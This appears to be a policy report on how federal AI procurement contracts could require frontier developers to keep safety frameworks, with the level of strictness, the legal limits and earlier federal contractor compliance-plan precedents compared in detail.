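# What a required frontier safety framework should contain in federal AI contracts

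## What a frontier safety framework is and how a federal contract could require one

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's written account of how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do when a model crosses a danger threshold. Severe risks are those that could cause mass casualties or damage on a national scale, such as help with building a biological weapon or an automated attack on a power grid. The companies that write these frameworks, called frontier developers, train models at or near the current limit of capability.

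Suppose a developer worries that its next model could guide someone with no laboratory training through producing a pathogen. Its framework requires a test before release, in which novices plan the work with the model's help and biologists grade the plans. The framework also sets a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which the developer must respond in a specified way. If the novices' plans match those of trained virologists, the model has reached the threshold, and the developer must add safeguards, such as filters that block the relevant answers and stronger protection against theft of the model. A named executive then reviews how the filters held up when testers attacked them and decides whether to release the model. A framework missing any of these parts does much less. Without a threshold, for instance, the developer would have no obligation to act on the test scores.

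Anthropic published the first document of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The same month, sixteen companies promised at an AI summit in Seoul to publish frameworks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025. The number may be a little higher now, because California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish one since January 2026.

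A federal buyer would be asking for a document that most of its likely suppliers already keep. Making that request legally binding in a contract is a separate problem.

### Routes into a federal contract

Agencies buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the common rules and standard clauses for federal purchasing, and many add their own supplement. The supplement for the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, is the GSAR. A contracting officer, the official with authority to award, administer and end a contract, builds each solicitation (the invitation to submit offers) from these clauses and can add terms specific to the purchase. The government can add a new condition at any level, from an act of Congress down to a single solicitation.

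*‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman 2026) ranks the routes by formal authority and visibility. The paper covers voluntary pre-release evaluation of models under Executive Order 14409, but the same routes would apply to a framework requirement.

The first way to require a framework is by statute. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act required agencies to buy information technology that people with disabilities can use, and vendors had to document that their products conformed. Other buyers began to demand the same documents, and many vendors found it cheaper to build accessibility into every product than to maintain a separate product line for the government. When Tillipman wrote in June 2026, Congress had passed no comparable law for frontier-model evaluation, and she thought it might never do so.

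The president can act without Congress. An executive order sets the policy, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turns it into a memorandum to agencies, and the purchasing rules then change. They can change slowly, through a formal amendment to the FAR or an agency supplement, or quickly, through a class deviation, which is an approved departure from the regulations for a whole class of contracts. The current administration has relied heavily on deviations. In its general rewrite of the FAR, the council that maintains the regulation releases model text and agencies should issue their own deviations within 30 days, according to the Department of Commerce's *PM 2026-06 FAR RFO Deviation* (2025).

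GSA (2026) set out how this works in memorandum RGO-2026-01. GSA's contracting offices may use deviation text immediately and must use it from a stated date. Contracting officers can add it to open solicitations, and to existing contracts if the contractor gets "appropriate consideration", meaning something of value in return. The deviation lasts until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the GSAR, and formal rulemaking with public comment comes afterwards. A deviation is probably the fastest way to put a framework requirement into many contracts at once, but it is fragile because GSA can rescind it.

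A clause requiring a framework may need OMB clearance, because it would largely be a demand for information. The FAR Council had to seek that clearance for the information contractors supply under another recent clause, FAR 52.222-90, as GSA noted in its deviation for that clause. GSA's rules also bar the GSAR from requiring a contractor certification unless 41 U.S.C. 1304 allows it, which would limit any attempt to make an executive sign for the truth of a safety report.

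Finally, an agency can write the condition into a single solicitation without making a general rule. The contracting officer can also consider it when judging whether a bidder is "responsible", meaning fit to perform the contract, as long as it bears on capability, security or performance. Under GSA's rules, an officer who finds a bidder not responsible must give the basis in writing and should avoid repeated findings on the same past-performance information, because they can amount to an unofficial ban.

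### Floor or discriminator

Whatever the route, the condition has to take a form that evaluators can apply, and Tillipman distinguishes two. A floor is a pass-or-fail requirement that a vendor must meet to win the award. A discriminator earns a vendor a better technical rating or makes it look like a lower risk, but vendors without it can still compete. She argues that a discriminator is often more powerful at first, because companies change their behaviour before anyone has announced a mandate, and that it tends to become a floor later.

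Her precedents come from cybersecurity. FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for federal use, began as OMB guidance, soon became a practical precondition for selling to agencies, and eventually got its own statute. The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification grew out of an information-control programme that an executive order created in 2010. Contractors fought it and won a narrower scheme and years of delay, but the Defense Department now enforces it through a standard contract clause. Two cases don't establish a general rule, and both programmes could build on an agreed technical baseline, which frontier safety mostly lacks.

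A floor, or minimum requirement, works when an official can check it with a yes or no, such as whether the developer has published a framework or whether the framework contains a particular item. On its own, a floor will let through a thin framework as well as a careful one. A discriminator, or factor for comparing bids, can reward the careful framework, but only if someone on the evaluation panel can tell the two apart. Tillipman doubts that agency purchasing teams could assess a cutting-edge model from scratch, and reading a framework critically takes some of the same knowledge.

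### What OMB already makes agencies request

The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or memorandum M-26-04, already sets documentation rules for agency purchases of large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots. It does not cover national security systems or models under free open-source licences. Its narrow purpose is to carry out Executive Order 14319, which requires LLMs bought by agencies to be truthful and ideologically neutral.

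In every LLM solicitation, agencies must request four items from the vendor:

- an acceptable use policy, which separates appropriate from inappropriate uses of the product
- a model, system or data card, which is a summary document that often covers training, identified risks and mitigations, and benchmark scores
- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides
- a channel through which users can report outputs that violate the principles

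An agency that needs more can request information on, among other things, the results and methods of bias evaluations, the use of red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) to find bias, and any changes made to satisfy a foreign regulator. OMB tells agencies to limit these extra requests to matters directly relevant to the two principles.

A frontier safety framework is on neither list. The most similar document is the model card, and the two are easy to confuse. A model card describes one product after the developer has tested it, while a framework commits the developer in advance to what it will test and what result would stop a release. A vendor can therefore provide an excellent model card without having decided what would count as too dangerous.

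M-26-04's contract mechanisms are still useful to a drafter. OMB tells agencies to label the requirements "material" to eligibility and payment, so that an agency can terminate the contract for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. According to Tillipman, the Department of Energy has already done this with an AI clause that applies to subcontractors at all tiers. Agencies may also score the disclosures when they compare offers, provided the solicitation lists a relevant evaluation factor, so the same documents can serve as both a minimum requirement and a basis for choosing between vendors. OMB also accounts for the common case in which an agency buys a model through a reseller that knows little about how the developer built it. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

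### GSA's AI clause, from March to October 2026

GSA has gone further and written a full contract clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, through three versions in seven months.

The first, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was a draft clause for all solicitations and contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) summarised it as covering data rights, disclosure, security and performance standards. GSA released the draft on 6 March through the comment process for its Schedules, the standing contracts from which agencies order commercial products, and initially gave industry two weeks to respond. Mondaq's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause For Schedule Contracts* (2026) reported that contractors would have had to use only American AI systems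 and, on request, produce system documentation consistent with the National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) AI Risk Management Framework.

Industry objected, and GSA published a rewritten draft in the Federal Register on 17 June. Holland & Knight's *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules For LLM Contractors* (2026) calls this a proposed rule, but GSA described the notice as a request for comment before a "deviation and/or formal rulemaking". The new draft also softened the terms for vendors. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), it exempts trade secrets from the documentation duties and gives vendors a right to written notice and a chance to cure before termination for cause.

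GSA issued the final text on 28 September as a class deviation, effective 19 October. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) has a useful comparison of the drafts, but its title is misleading because it calls the deviation a final rule. The main changes were as follows.

| | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases covered | All AI capabilities | LLMs that process government data, with exceptions for incidental uses (Holland & Knight) | Purchases in which an LLM is a "material feature" and government data goes directly into it or comes out of it (Mondaq) |
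| Foreign AI | Ban on non-U.S. components (Mondaq) | Ban removed | Contractors must maximise use of U.S. systems and disclose changes made for foreign governments |
| Supply chain | Contractor answers for its AI "service providers" (Mondaq) | Separate clauses for four supplier roles | Duties pass to subcontractors that do AI work and handle government data |
| Bias | "Commercial efforts" to follow the Unbiased AI Principles | Detailed duties of truthfulness and neutrality | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |

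The deviation binds GSA's own contracting offices, and GSA planned to add the clause to its Schedules in an update due on 6 November, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. An agency that buys a model under its own contract, rather than a GSA one, does not have to use the clause.

### Whether any current clause requires a framework

The final clause does contain safety terms. The government may run automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chooses, and may suspend use at any time (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, FedScoop, 2026). The contractor must tell the government within seven calendar days of a material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails. It must give 30 days' notice before adding or replacing a model, and report a security incident or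 a known material violation of the clause within 72 hours (Legal 500, *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause*, 2026). It must also give the government commercially reasonable means of human oversight and a record of the steps an AI agent takes (MeriTalk, *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*).

None of these accounts describes a duty to have, publish or follow a frontier safety framework. But they are summaries, so a drafter should check the clause itself in RGO-2026-01 before assuming it doesn't impose one. M-26-04 contains no such duty, and the Energy Department's clause concerns the Unbiased AI Principles. There is probably no federal clause in force that requires a framework, though defence contracts and other agencies' supplements may contain AI terms that these summaries don't cover.

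The existing safety terms apply only after a model is released. A notice that guardrails have weakened helps an agency that already runs the model, but it doesn't show whether the developer tested for biological or cyber risks before release, or what result would have made the developer stop. A contractor could meet every deadline in the clause even if the model's developer had no framework.

Adding a framework duty to this clause would also take more than an extra paragraph. GSA moved the supply-chain duties towards whoever handles government data, much as Nvidia had urged in its comments: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." But only a model's developer can write its framework. The clause covers a developer that hosts its own model for an agency, because that developer handles the data. When an integrator runs a licensed or downloadable model on its own servers,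 however, the developer may never handle government data, and a duty tied to the data would not apply to it. A framework requirement therefore needs its own rule for reaching the developer, such as a duty on the prime contractor to supply models only from developers that meet the condition.

GSA has promised formal rulemaking with a public comment period, which would be the natural place to raise this. At the start of October, it had given no dates. On 17 November, Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026) still treated the rulemaking as a separate process, and as of December 2026 GSA does not appear to have proposed a rule to codify the September text. In the meantime, GSA accepts comments through the website for the overhaul of its regulations.

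## How much to require: publication, minimum content or an adequacy standard

A contract could require a framework at one of three levels of strictness. Under a publication-only condition, the developer must have a framework and publish it, but decides what it contains. Under a minimum-content condition, every framework must contain specified elements, such as a test for each severe risk and the name of a responsible executive. Under an adequacy standard, a framework is acceptable only if the government has judged its tests, thresholds and safeguards good enough.

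Suppose a developer's framework has one line on cyberattacks, which states that the company will take appropriate measures if a model significantly increases cyber risk. Publishing that line would satisfy a publication-only condition. It would probably also satisfy a minimum-content list that requires "a cyber threshold and a response", because it includes both, though vaguely. A reviewer applying an adequacy standard could reject it, provided the government had determined what makes a cyber threshold adequate.

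| | Publication only | Minimum elements | Adequacy standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the contracting officer can check | A framework is public and in force | Each listed item is present and in the required form | A technical body has found that the framework meets the standard |
| What the developer still decides alone | All of the contents, and when to change them | How strict the tests, thresholds and safeguards are | How to meet the standard, and whether to exceed it |
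| Cost to the government | Almost nothing | Drafting the list and reading each framework against it | Writing the standard, hiring experts to apply it and hearing disputes |
| Cost to the developer | Almost nothing if it already publishes | Some rewriting, perhaps a separate document for federal buyers | Evidence for reviewers, possible delay and the risk of losing federal sales |

SB 53 already makes the largest developers publish, so a publication-only condition would mainly add a contract remedy and reach some smaller suppliers.

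### The case for publication only

Few organisations argue that federal policy should require only publication, but several arguments for light rules apply well to contracts, including speed. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) assessed every provision of OpenAI's identically titled proposal for federal legislation (2026) and rated transparency as the duty that Congress could set up soonest, because templates already exist in the developers' own frameworks, SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice. An agency could use the same templates just as easily.

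The science also changes quickly, as the revisions to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy show. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them from the last four months of that period. In October 2024 the company stopped naming its tests in advance because the most accurate ones changed too often for its board to approve each of them. It also moved from testing every three months to every six because the shorter interval had led teams to run tests often at the expense of improving them. Anthropic had finished one round three days late under the old rule, which would have been a breach if a federal contract had copied that rule.

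In December 2025, Anthropic drew on this kind of experience to argue for "flexible, lightweight requirements" in federal law that would not lock in technical methods. But its proposal still included minimum standards, so it doesn't support requiring publication without any content rules.

Safeguards imposed on thin evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared. This dilemma, which an analysis for the California State Assembly took from the International AI Safety Report, underlies the argument. A publication rule lets the government learn from what developers do before it decides what to require.

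Light rules also keep more suppliers in the market. Khan warns that audits and evaluations could become a costly barrier for a startup about to reach the frontier, and that a ban on buying unevaluated models could leave agencies with only a few incumbents to buy from. Size thresholds partly address this concern. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal, for instance, would cover only developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Small companies would be exempt, but a company just over the thresholds would have the same duties as OpenAI.

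Finally, publication suits purchasing teams with little technical expertise, because anyone can confirm that a document is public.

The weakness of requiring only publication is that the developer sets its own test. As Khan points out, a developer under OpenAI's proposal would write the framework, write the reports on it and decide what to redact. OpenAI would add a yearly outside audit, but the auditor would only check compliance with the developer's own framework, however little it promised. Studies of disclosure rules in other fields have also found that disclosures tend to become formulaic over time, and a publication-only condition does nothing to prevent this.

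### The case for requiring more

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, has made the fullest case for an adequacy standard. In August 2026 it published a plan for federal legislation, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. ARI calls the state publication laws necessary steps but argues that they do not guarantee adequate frameworks. Under its plan a federal regulator would set the minimum, and each framework would have to cover five areas:

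- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- offensive cyber capability
- automated AI research and development
- harmful manipulation, such as large influence operations
- autonomy, including loss of control

For each area, the developer would have to explain how it tests for the risk and why those tests are sufficient. It would have to express its thresholds as model behaviour or test results, and state when it will notify federal authorities and under what conditions it will stop development or deployment. If the government and the developer disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer would halt until they resolved the dispute.

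The regulator would revise the minimum on a fixed cycle, using developers' commitments, independent research and its own examiners' findings. It could relax a technical requirement when the science improved, but never if that reduced the public's safety margin. If one developer proved that a stronger safeguard worked, the regulator could require it of every developer in the next cycle. That rewards good practice in one sense, but it may also discourage developers from demonstrating costly safeguards that they would then have to keep forever.

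ARI separates a compliance review, which checks whether the developer does what its framework promises, from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework is good enough. It would eventually phase in accredited private examiners for some compliance work, but would always reserve adequacy reviews for the government. A contracting officer therefore couldn't apply ARI's standard without outside help. The contract would have to refer to a technical body's finding on adequacy, and no technical body issues such findings today.

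An adequacy standard could also make government decisions more predictable for developers. ARI claims that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models based on unspecified criteria. A written standard with a right of appeal would be formally stricter than the present arrangement, but companies could plan for it.

Three months before the blueprint, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) suggested a more direct use of contracts. In a letter to President Trump on 11 May, ARI's president, Brad Carson, proposed making federal contracts conditional on a completed pre-deployment evaluation and a "greenlight for release". The evaluation would follow best practices from NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models under agreements with developers.

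This condition would test the model, whereas a framework requirement tests the developer's plan. A buyer who wants assurance about both needs both requirements, because a model may pass every current test even though its developer has no plan for a more dangerous successor, and a careful framework does not prove that any particular model is safe.

The letter also raises a problem specific to government buyers, which is that an agency may be negotiating or litigating with a developer whose product federal reviewers are judging. A safety finding could then become a bargaining tool, so ARI proposes recusal rules for reviewers from an agency in an active contract dispute with the company.

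A minimum-content requirement falls between a publication requirement and an adequacy standard. A contracting officer can enforce more of it if the drafter specifies the form of each element as well as its topic. Under ARI's rule on thresholds, for example, an officer who is not a cyber expert could reject a promise to act when a model "significantly increases cyber risk", because it describes neither behaviour nor a test result.

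A threshold that is too lax is harder to catch. A developer could set its cyber threshold at the ability to shut down a national power grid without human help. The officer would have to accept that threshold because it describes behaviour and so has the right form, even if an expert thought it absurdly high.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed

OpenAI published its proposal on 2 June 2026, and Anthropic (2026) followed eight days later with its Advanced AI Framework, which despite the name is a proposal for legislation. Both companies would require published frameworks, outside checks and penalties. Both would also set minimum elements for a framework's contents, but not a standard for whether those contents are adequate.

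Anthropic lists four required elements. The framework would have to identify the models it covers, name the corporate officer accountable for it, describe the process for changing it, and describe how the developer evaluates each of four risks (biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control and automated research), with the standards, tests and safeguards used. The developer would certify its compliance every year. OpenAI asks for an account of how a company evaluates severe risks, applies safeguards, makes deployment decisions and tracks progress towards AI systems that improve themselves.

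Unlike ARI's list, neither company's list expressly requires a capability threshold. A drafter who copied either company's list would have to add one. Otherwise, a developer could describe its tests at length in the framework without specifying what result would lead it to act.

The two companies disagree more sharply over the government's power to stop a release. Under OpenAI's proposal, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before public release, but CAISI could only recommend safeguards. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan objects that this would make the requirement weakest when CAISI was busiest.

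Anthropic has proposed several ways to block or deter dangerous releases. In one, an agency could fine a developer, bar it from deploying further models or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic suggests that the agency act only on a short list of violations, not merely on its own view of the risk. The list would include a finding, by the developer or an independent evaluator, that a deployed model poses a significant risk of catastrophe. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), these ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington and were sure to bring accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance.

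OpenAI's proposal has the more useful idea for a federal buyer, which is to bar agencies from running unevaluated frontier systems on government-owned devices and from buying products that rely on unevaluated frontier models in sensitive contexts. The evaluation would cover the deployed system, including its safeguards, as well as the underlying model. Khan considers these restrictions among the more enforceable parts of the plan because the government controls its own purchasing and needs no new authority. But a recognised evaluation has to exist first, and the field has no agreed way to measure the risks of loss of control and self-improvement.

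The same gap is also an obstacle to an adequacy standard for frameworks, and money would only partly help. Khan reads a draft House bill as implying about $100 million a year for CAISI, and thinks that competing with industry salaries to hire scarce experts would strain that budget more than computing costs would.

### How each level would have handled Anthropic's rewrite

In February 2026 Anthropic removed the best-known promise in its framework, which makes this a good test case for the three levels. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe the earlier policy as a commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels". This implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not put those measures in place.

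Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, replaced that promise with narrower ones. The company now commits to delaying a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match the model and it cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also commits to a delay if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and its own protection falls short of theirs. Anthropic moved its most demanding security measures, those against theft by well-resourced states, into recommendations for the whole industry.

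Anthropic reasoned that a developer who pauses alone may hand the lead to competitors with weaker protections. It kept its existing safeguards and added a public roadmap of non-binding safety goals and a risk report every three to six months. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. Williams and Freund began with a negative view but came to prefer honesty about constraints to a promise that the company would not keep.

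A publication-only condition would have required nothing of Anthropic, which had a public framework both the day before the rewrite and the day after. The contract might also have covered the wrong document. Since December 2025, Anthropic has used a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. Either document would satisfy a clause requiring "a published framework", so Anthropic could rewrite one and rely on the other. A drafter should require the developer to name the document that the contract makes binding.

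Adding a duty to follow the framework would not have changed much, because a developer can weaken its framework and still comply. Anthropic's board, for example, can approve amendments to the Responsible Scaling Policy in consultation with the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

If contracts require minimum elements, whether a framework passes depends on which elements are listed. Version 3.0 would have failed part of the list that Anthropic proposed four months later, because its table of thresholds has no entry for offensive cyber operations. The compliance framework does cover cyber, but Anthropic's summary of it doesn't mention automated research, which version 3.0 covers. Together, the two documents could probably satisfy the list.

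But most minimum-content lists would not have caught Anthropic dropping its promise to pause. If the contract had asked the developer to state when it would delay a release, Anthropic could have answered by citing its two competitor scenarios. To catch the change, the contract would have had to specify part of the answer. For example, it could have barred the developer from supplying the government with a model past a threshold until the matching safeguards were in place, whatever competitors did. That rule is narrower than the old promise because it covers only supply to the government, not training. A contracting officer could also enforce it.

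Under an adequacy standard like ARI's, Anthropic could still have rewritten its policy, but a federal reviewer would have compared the new text with the minimum. The rewrite would have failed only if the regulator had already included a promise to pause in that minimum. Anthropic would then have had to restore the promise or lose the contract.

A common standard would partly address Anthropic's worry about pausing alone, since every federal supplier would face the same rule. It would not bind a developer willing to give up federal sales. Anthropic writes that its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which safety arguments are adequate.

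The old commitment was also weaker than it looked. According to Williams and Freund, the second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached or was about to reach a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. They also report that Anthropic argued the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. A contract would strengthen that incentive, because the developer could also lose federal revenue. Someone other than the developer therefore needs to check whether a model has reached a strict threshold.

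### Legal limits on what a contract can demand

The legal risk depends partly on who imposes the condition. Congress could require frameworks by statute. A president acting alone usually relies on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949 (the Procurement Act), which authorises policies that serve an "economical and efficient" purchasing system. In *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld wage and price limits for contractors because it found a sufficiently close link between the limits and the government's own costs.

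Other courts have since read the act more narrowly. In *Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022), the Eleventh Circuit found that the act probably did not authorise a vaccine mandate for contractors' employees. In 2024, the Tenth Circuit upheld a $15 minimum wage for contractors in *Bradford v. Department of Labor*, but the Ninth Circuit rejected the same minimum wage in *Nebraska v. Su*.

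A framework requirement is plausibly linked to efficiency when it concerns the product the agency is buying. An agency loses money if it builds a service on a model that the developer has to withdraw, or if an attacker uses the model to attack federal systems. The link is weaker for a developer's internal research models, which the agency may never use. A drafter relying on the Procurement Act should therefore record how each element supports the performance, security or continuity of what the government buys.

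Competition law also limits what agencies can require, because a solicitation may include restrictive requirements only as far as the agency's needs demand or a law authorises. A company that could not meet a requirement could protest to the Government Accountability Office, and the agency would have to show that the requirement was reasonably necessary. A requirement to publish a framework would be fairly easy to defend, but it would be harder to justify letting only models with federal approval compete, particularly for a tool that summarises public web pages. OpenAI's limit to sensitive contexts would help, because an agency buying a model to defend its networks can explain why it needs a tested one.

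Commercial purchasing rules also support requiring publication rather than government approval. They generally favour customary commercial terms unless a law or executive order requires otherwise. Frontier developers customarily publish their frameworks but don't usually submit them to the government for approval.

The First Amendment objection, unlike the other two, is strongest against requiring publication. Under *Zauderer* (1985), the government may, within limits, require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit found that California had probably compelled speech unlawfully by making social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories of content such as hate speech. A developer could argue that its opinion on whether a model poses a catastrophic risk is closer to those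 reports than to a factual label. A requirement to publish a list of tests and results would be easier to defend.

Because a contractor can refuse the contract, the objection is weaker than it would be against a general law, but it could still succeed. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a funding condition that required groups to adopt a government position even outside the funded programme. No court appears to have applied that reasoning to a frontier safety framework.

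The safer clause would require the developer to give the agency a framework covering the model on offer and to report facts about tests and safeguards. This would allow somewhat less public scrutiny, but the loss would be small for developers already subject to SB 53.

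## What earlier compliance-plan requirements for federal contractors show

Federal contractors have had to write compliance plans for decades. Four of these requirements are similar enough to a framework clause to be useful comparisons: the code of business ethics, the anti-trafficking compliance plan, the small business subcontracting plan and, until January 2025, the written affirmative action program. In each case the government required contractors to write down their internal procedures but was much less consistent about reading them.

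The clause numbers below may soon change. The FAR Council is rewriting the whole regulation, and Wiley Rein's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026) reports that it may renumber every clause to begin with 52.4. By 18 September 2026, the council had released eight of 12 planned proposals, according to the National Law Review's *RFO Round Two* (2026). These include mainly stylistic changes to Part 3, which governs the ethics code. The proposals for Part 19, on small business, and Part 22, which covers trafficking, seem not to have been released yet.

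Many agencies already use interim text. The FAR Council's *FAR Overhaul New Model Deviation Text for Part 19* (2025) announced a new version of the small business rules, and the Department of Homeland Security said its own version preserves most substantive requirements. In November, an OMB official still described the overhaul as "in the middle of being completed", according to MeriTalk's *OMB Pursues Major Overhaul of Federal Purchasing Rules, Government Systems* (2026). The thresholds here come from the codified FAR in early 2026, so anyone borrowing from these clauses should check the buying agency's deviation text.

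### The ethics code and internal control system

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *3.1004 Contract clauses* requires the ethics clause in any contract that the agency expects to exceed $7.5 million and last at least 120 days. The requirement dates from *Contractor Code of Business Ethics and Conduct*, a rule published in the Federal Register in November 2007.

The current clause is the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.203-13 Contractor Code of Business Ethics and Conduct* (2021). Within 30 days of award, the contractor must have a written code and make a copy available to every employee working on the contract. The clause doesn't specify what the code must contain.

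It is far more specific about the training programme and internal control system, which are due within 90 days. At a minimum, the control system must include:

- a sufficiently senior person in charge, with adequate resources
- periodic reviews of company practices, including audits to detect crime and checks on whether the programme works
- a hotline or similar channel for anonymous or confidential reports
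- discipline for misconduct and for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it
- full cooperation with government audits and investigations

The ethics clause exempts small businesses and companies selling commercial products or services from the programme and control system requirements. Copying the commercial exemption into a framework clause could exempt most of the developers the requirement was meant to reach, because agencies often buy AI models as commercial services.

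The contractor must tell the agency's inspector general in writing, and copy the contracting officer, if it has credible evidence of certain federal crimes, such as fraud or bribery, or of a civil False Claims Act violation connected with the contract. Its control system must provide for these disclosures until at least three years after final payment. The contractor doesn't have to send its code to the government or report on it regularly.

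The clause sets no specific penalty for a missing or poor code. But under a separate part of the FAR, an agency can suspend or debar a contractor, excluding it from new federal contracts, if one of the contractor's senior people knowingly fails to disclose such evidence in time.

This design makes the code hard to audit. Contractors don't file their codes, so the government has no central record for counting how many are missing, and a contracting officer may never see a code unless something has gone wrong. The disclosure duty is easier to enforce. An investigator who finds an old email about a bribe can ask when the company learned of the bribe and whether it told the inspector general. The equivalent for a framework would be a duty to report credible evidence that a model had crossed a threshold without the promised safeguards.

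### The anti-trafficking compliance plan

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *22.1705 Solicitation provision and contract clause* requires every federal contract to include a clause against human trafficking. The clause bans practices such as confiscating workers' passports and charging them recruitment fees. The regulation's *52.222-50 Combating Trafficking in Persons* (2025) defines a contractor's agents to include independent contractors, which matters because outside recruiters often hire the workers most at risk.

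Contractors have to write a compliance plan only if the part of the contract for supplies acquired or services performed outside the United States is worth more than $700,000. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.222-56 Certification Regarding Trafficking in Persons Compliance Plan* (2025) excludes commercially available off-the-shelf goods. The threshold was $500,000 when the government introduced the requirement through the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation; Ending Trafficking in Persons* (2015).

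The plan has to suit the size of the contract and the risk in the work. It must cover five subjects:

- a programme to make employees aware of the rules
- a way to report violations without fear of retaliation
- recruitment and wages, including the ban on recruitment fees
- housing, if the contractor provides or arranges it
- procedures for preventing, monitoring and stopping trafficking by subcontractors and agents

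The contractor posts the relevant parts of its plan at the workplace and on its website, but gives the plan to the contracting officer only on request. The government routinely receives just a certificate. The winning bidder certifies before award, and again every year, that it has a plan and that, after due diligence, it either found no violations or has dealt with those it found.

A contracting officer who receives credible information about a violation must notify the agency's inspector general and its debarment official. The officer may also order the contractor to take specific steps or enforce its own plan, according to the rule's text as published by J. J. Keller, a compliance-information company. Penalties can extend to suspension or debarment.

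The contractor's plan can affect the penalty. According to Marshall Group's *Combating Trafficking in Persons US Policy*, a company document that restates the clause, if the contractor had a plan, was following it and took appropriate remedial action, the contracting officer may treat that as a mitigating factor. Refusing the officer's order to enforce the plan is an aggravating factor. A contractor therefore has a reason to follow its plan even if nobody has asked to see it.

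The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the use of foreign workers on US contracts overseas in 2014, before the plan requirement took effect. It found that agencies lacked clear guidance on which recruitment fees were permissible. A ban on fees is hard to enforce if the fees aren't defined. The FAR Council added a detailed definition of recruitment fees in December 2018.

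GAO's 2021 review of the Defense Department found continuing weaknesses in how it oversaw contractors on human trafficking and reported related investigations. The finding is about the department's own work, so it doesn't show how many contractors had poor plans. But a yearly certificate is of little use if the official who receives it doesn't know when to question it.

A framework that promises action only when a model "significantly increases cyber risk" would leave a contracting officer in much the same position.

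### The small business subcontracting plan

Subcontracting plans give the government by far the most to check. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *19.708 Contract clauses* generally requires one from a large company if its contract exceeds $900,000, or $2 million for public construction, and offers subcontracting opportunities.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.219-9 Small Business Subcontracting Plan* (2025) lists 15 required elements. The most important are separate goals for six categories of business, such as all small businesses and those owned by women or veterans, each stated in dollars and as a percentage of the company's planned subcontracting. The company must also explain how it set the goals, name the employee who runs the programme and describe the records it will keep.

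A company that plans $10 million in subcontracts might set a small business goal of $3 million, or 30 percent. It negotiates that goal with the contracting officer, and the agreed plan becomes part of the contract. A bidder that fails to submit and negotiate a plan when the officer asks for one is ineligible for the award. For a plan specific to one contract, the company reports its results every six months. If the contracting officer rejects a report, the company has 30 days to correct it.

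Failure to comply with the plan in good faith is a material breach of contract, and the government can count it against the company in later awards. A separate clause, FAR 52.219-16, adds liquidated damages, which are set in advance by a formula. If the company above spent only $2 million with small businesses and the officer decided, after giving it a chance to respond, that it had not made a good-faith effort, it could owe the $1 million shortfall.

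Even this plan often went unsupervised once the contract was signed. In 2020 GAO reviewed 26 contracts with subcontracting plans at the Defense Logistics Agency, GSA, NASA and the Navy. For about half of the contracts, the agencies did not make sure that contractors met their reporting requirements. For about half, they also could not show that they had followed the procedures for having a Small Business Administration representative review the plan before award. The Small Business Administration could document almost none of the compliance reviews it had conducted between 2016 and 2018.

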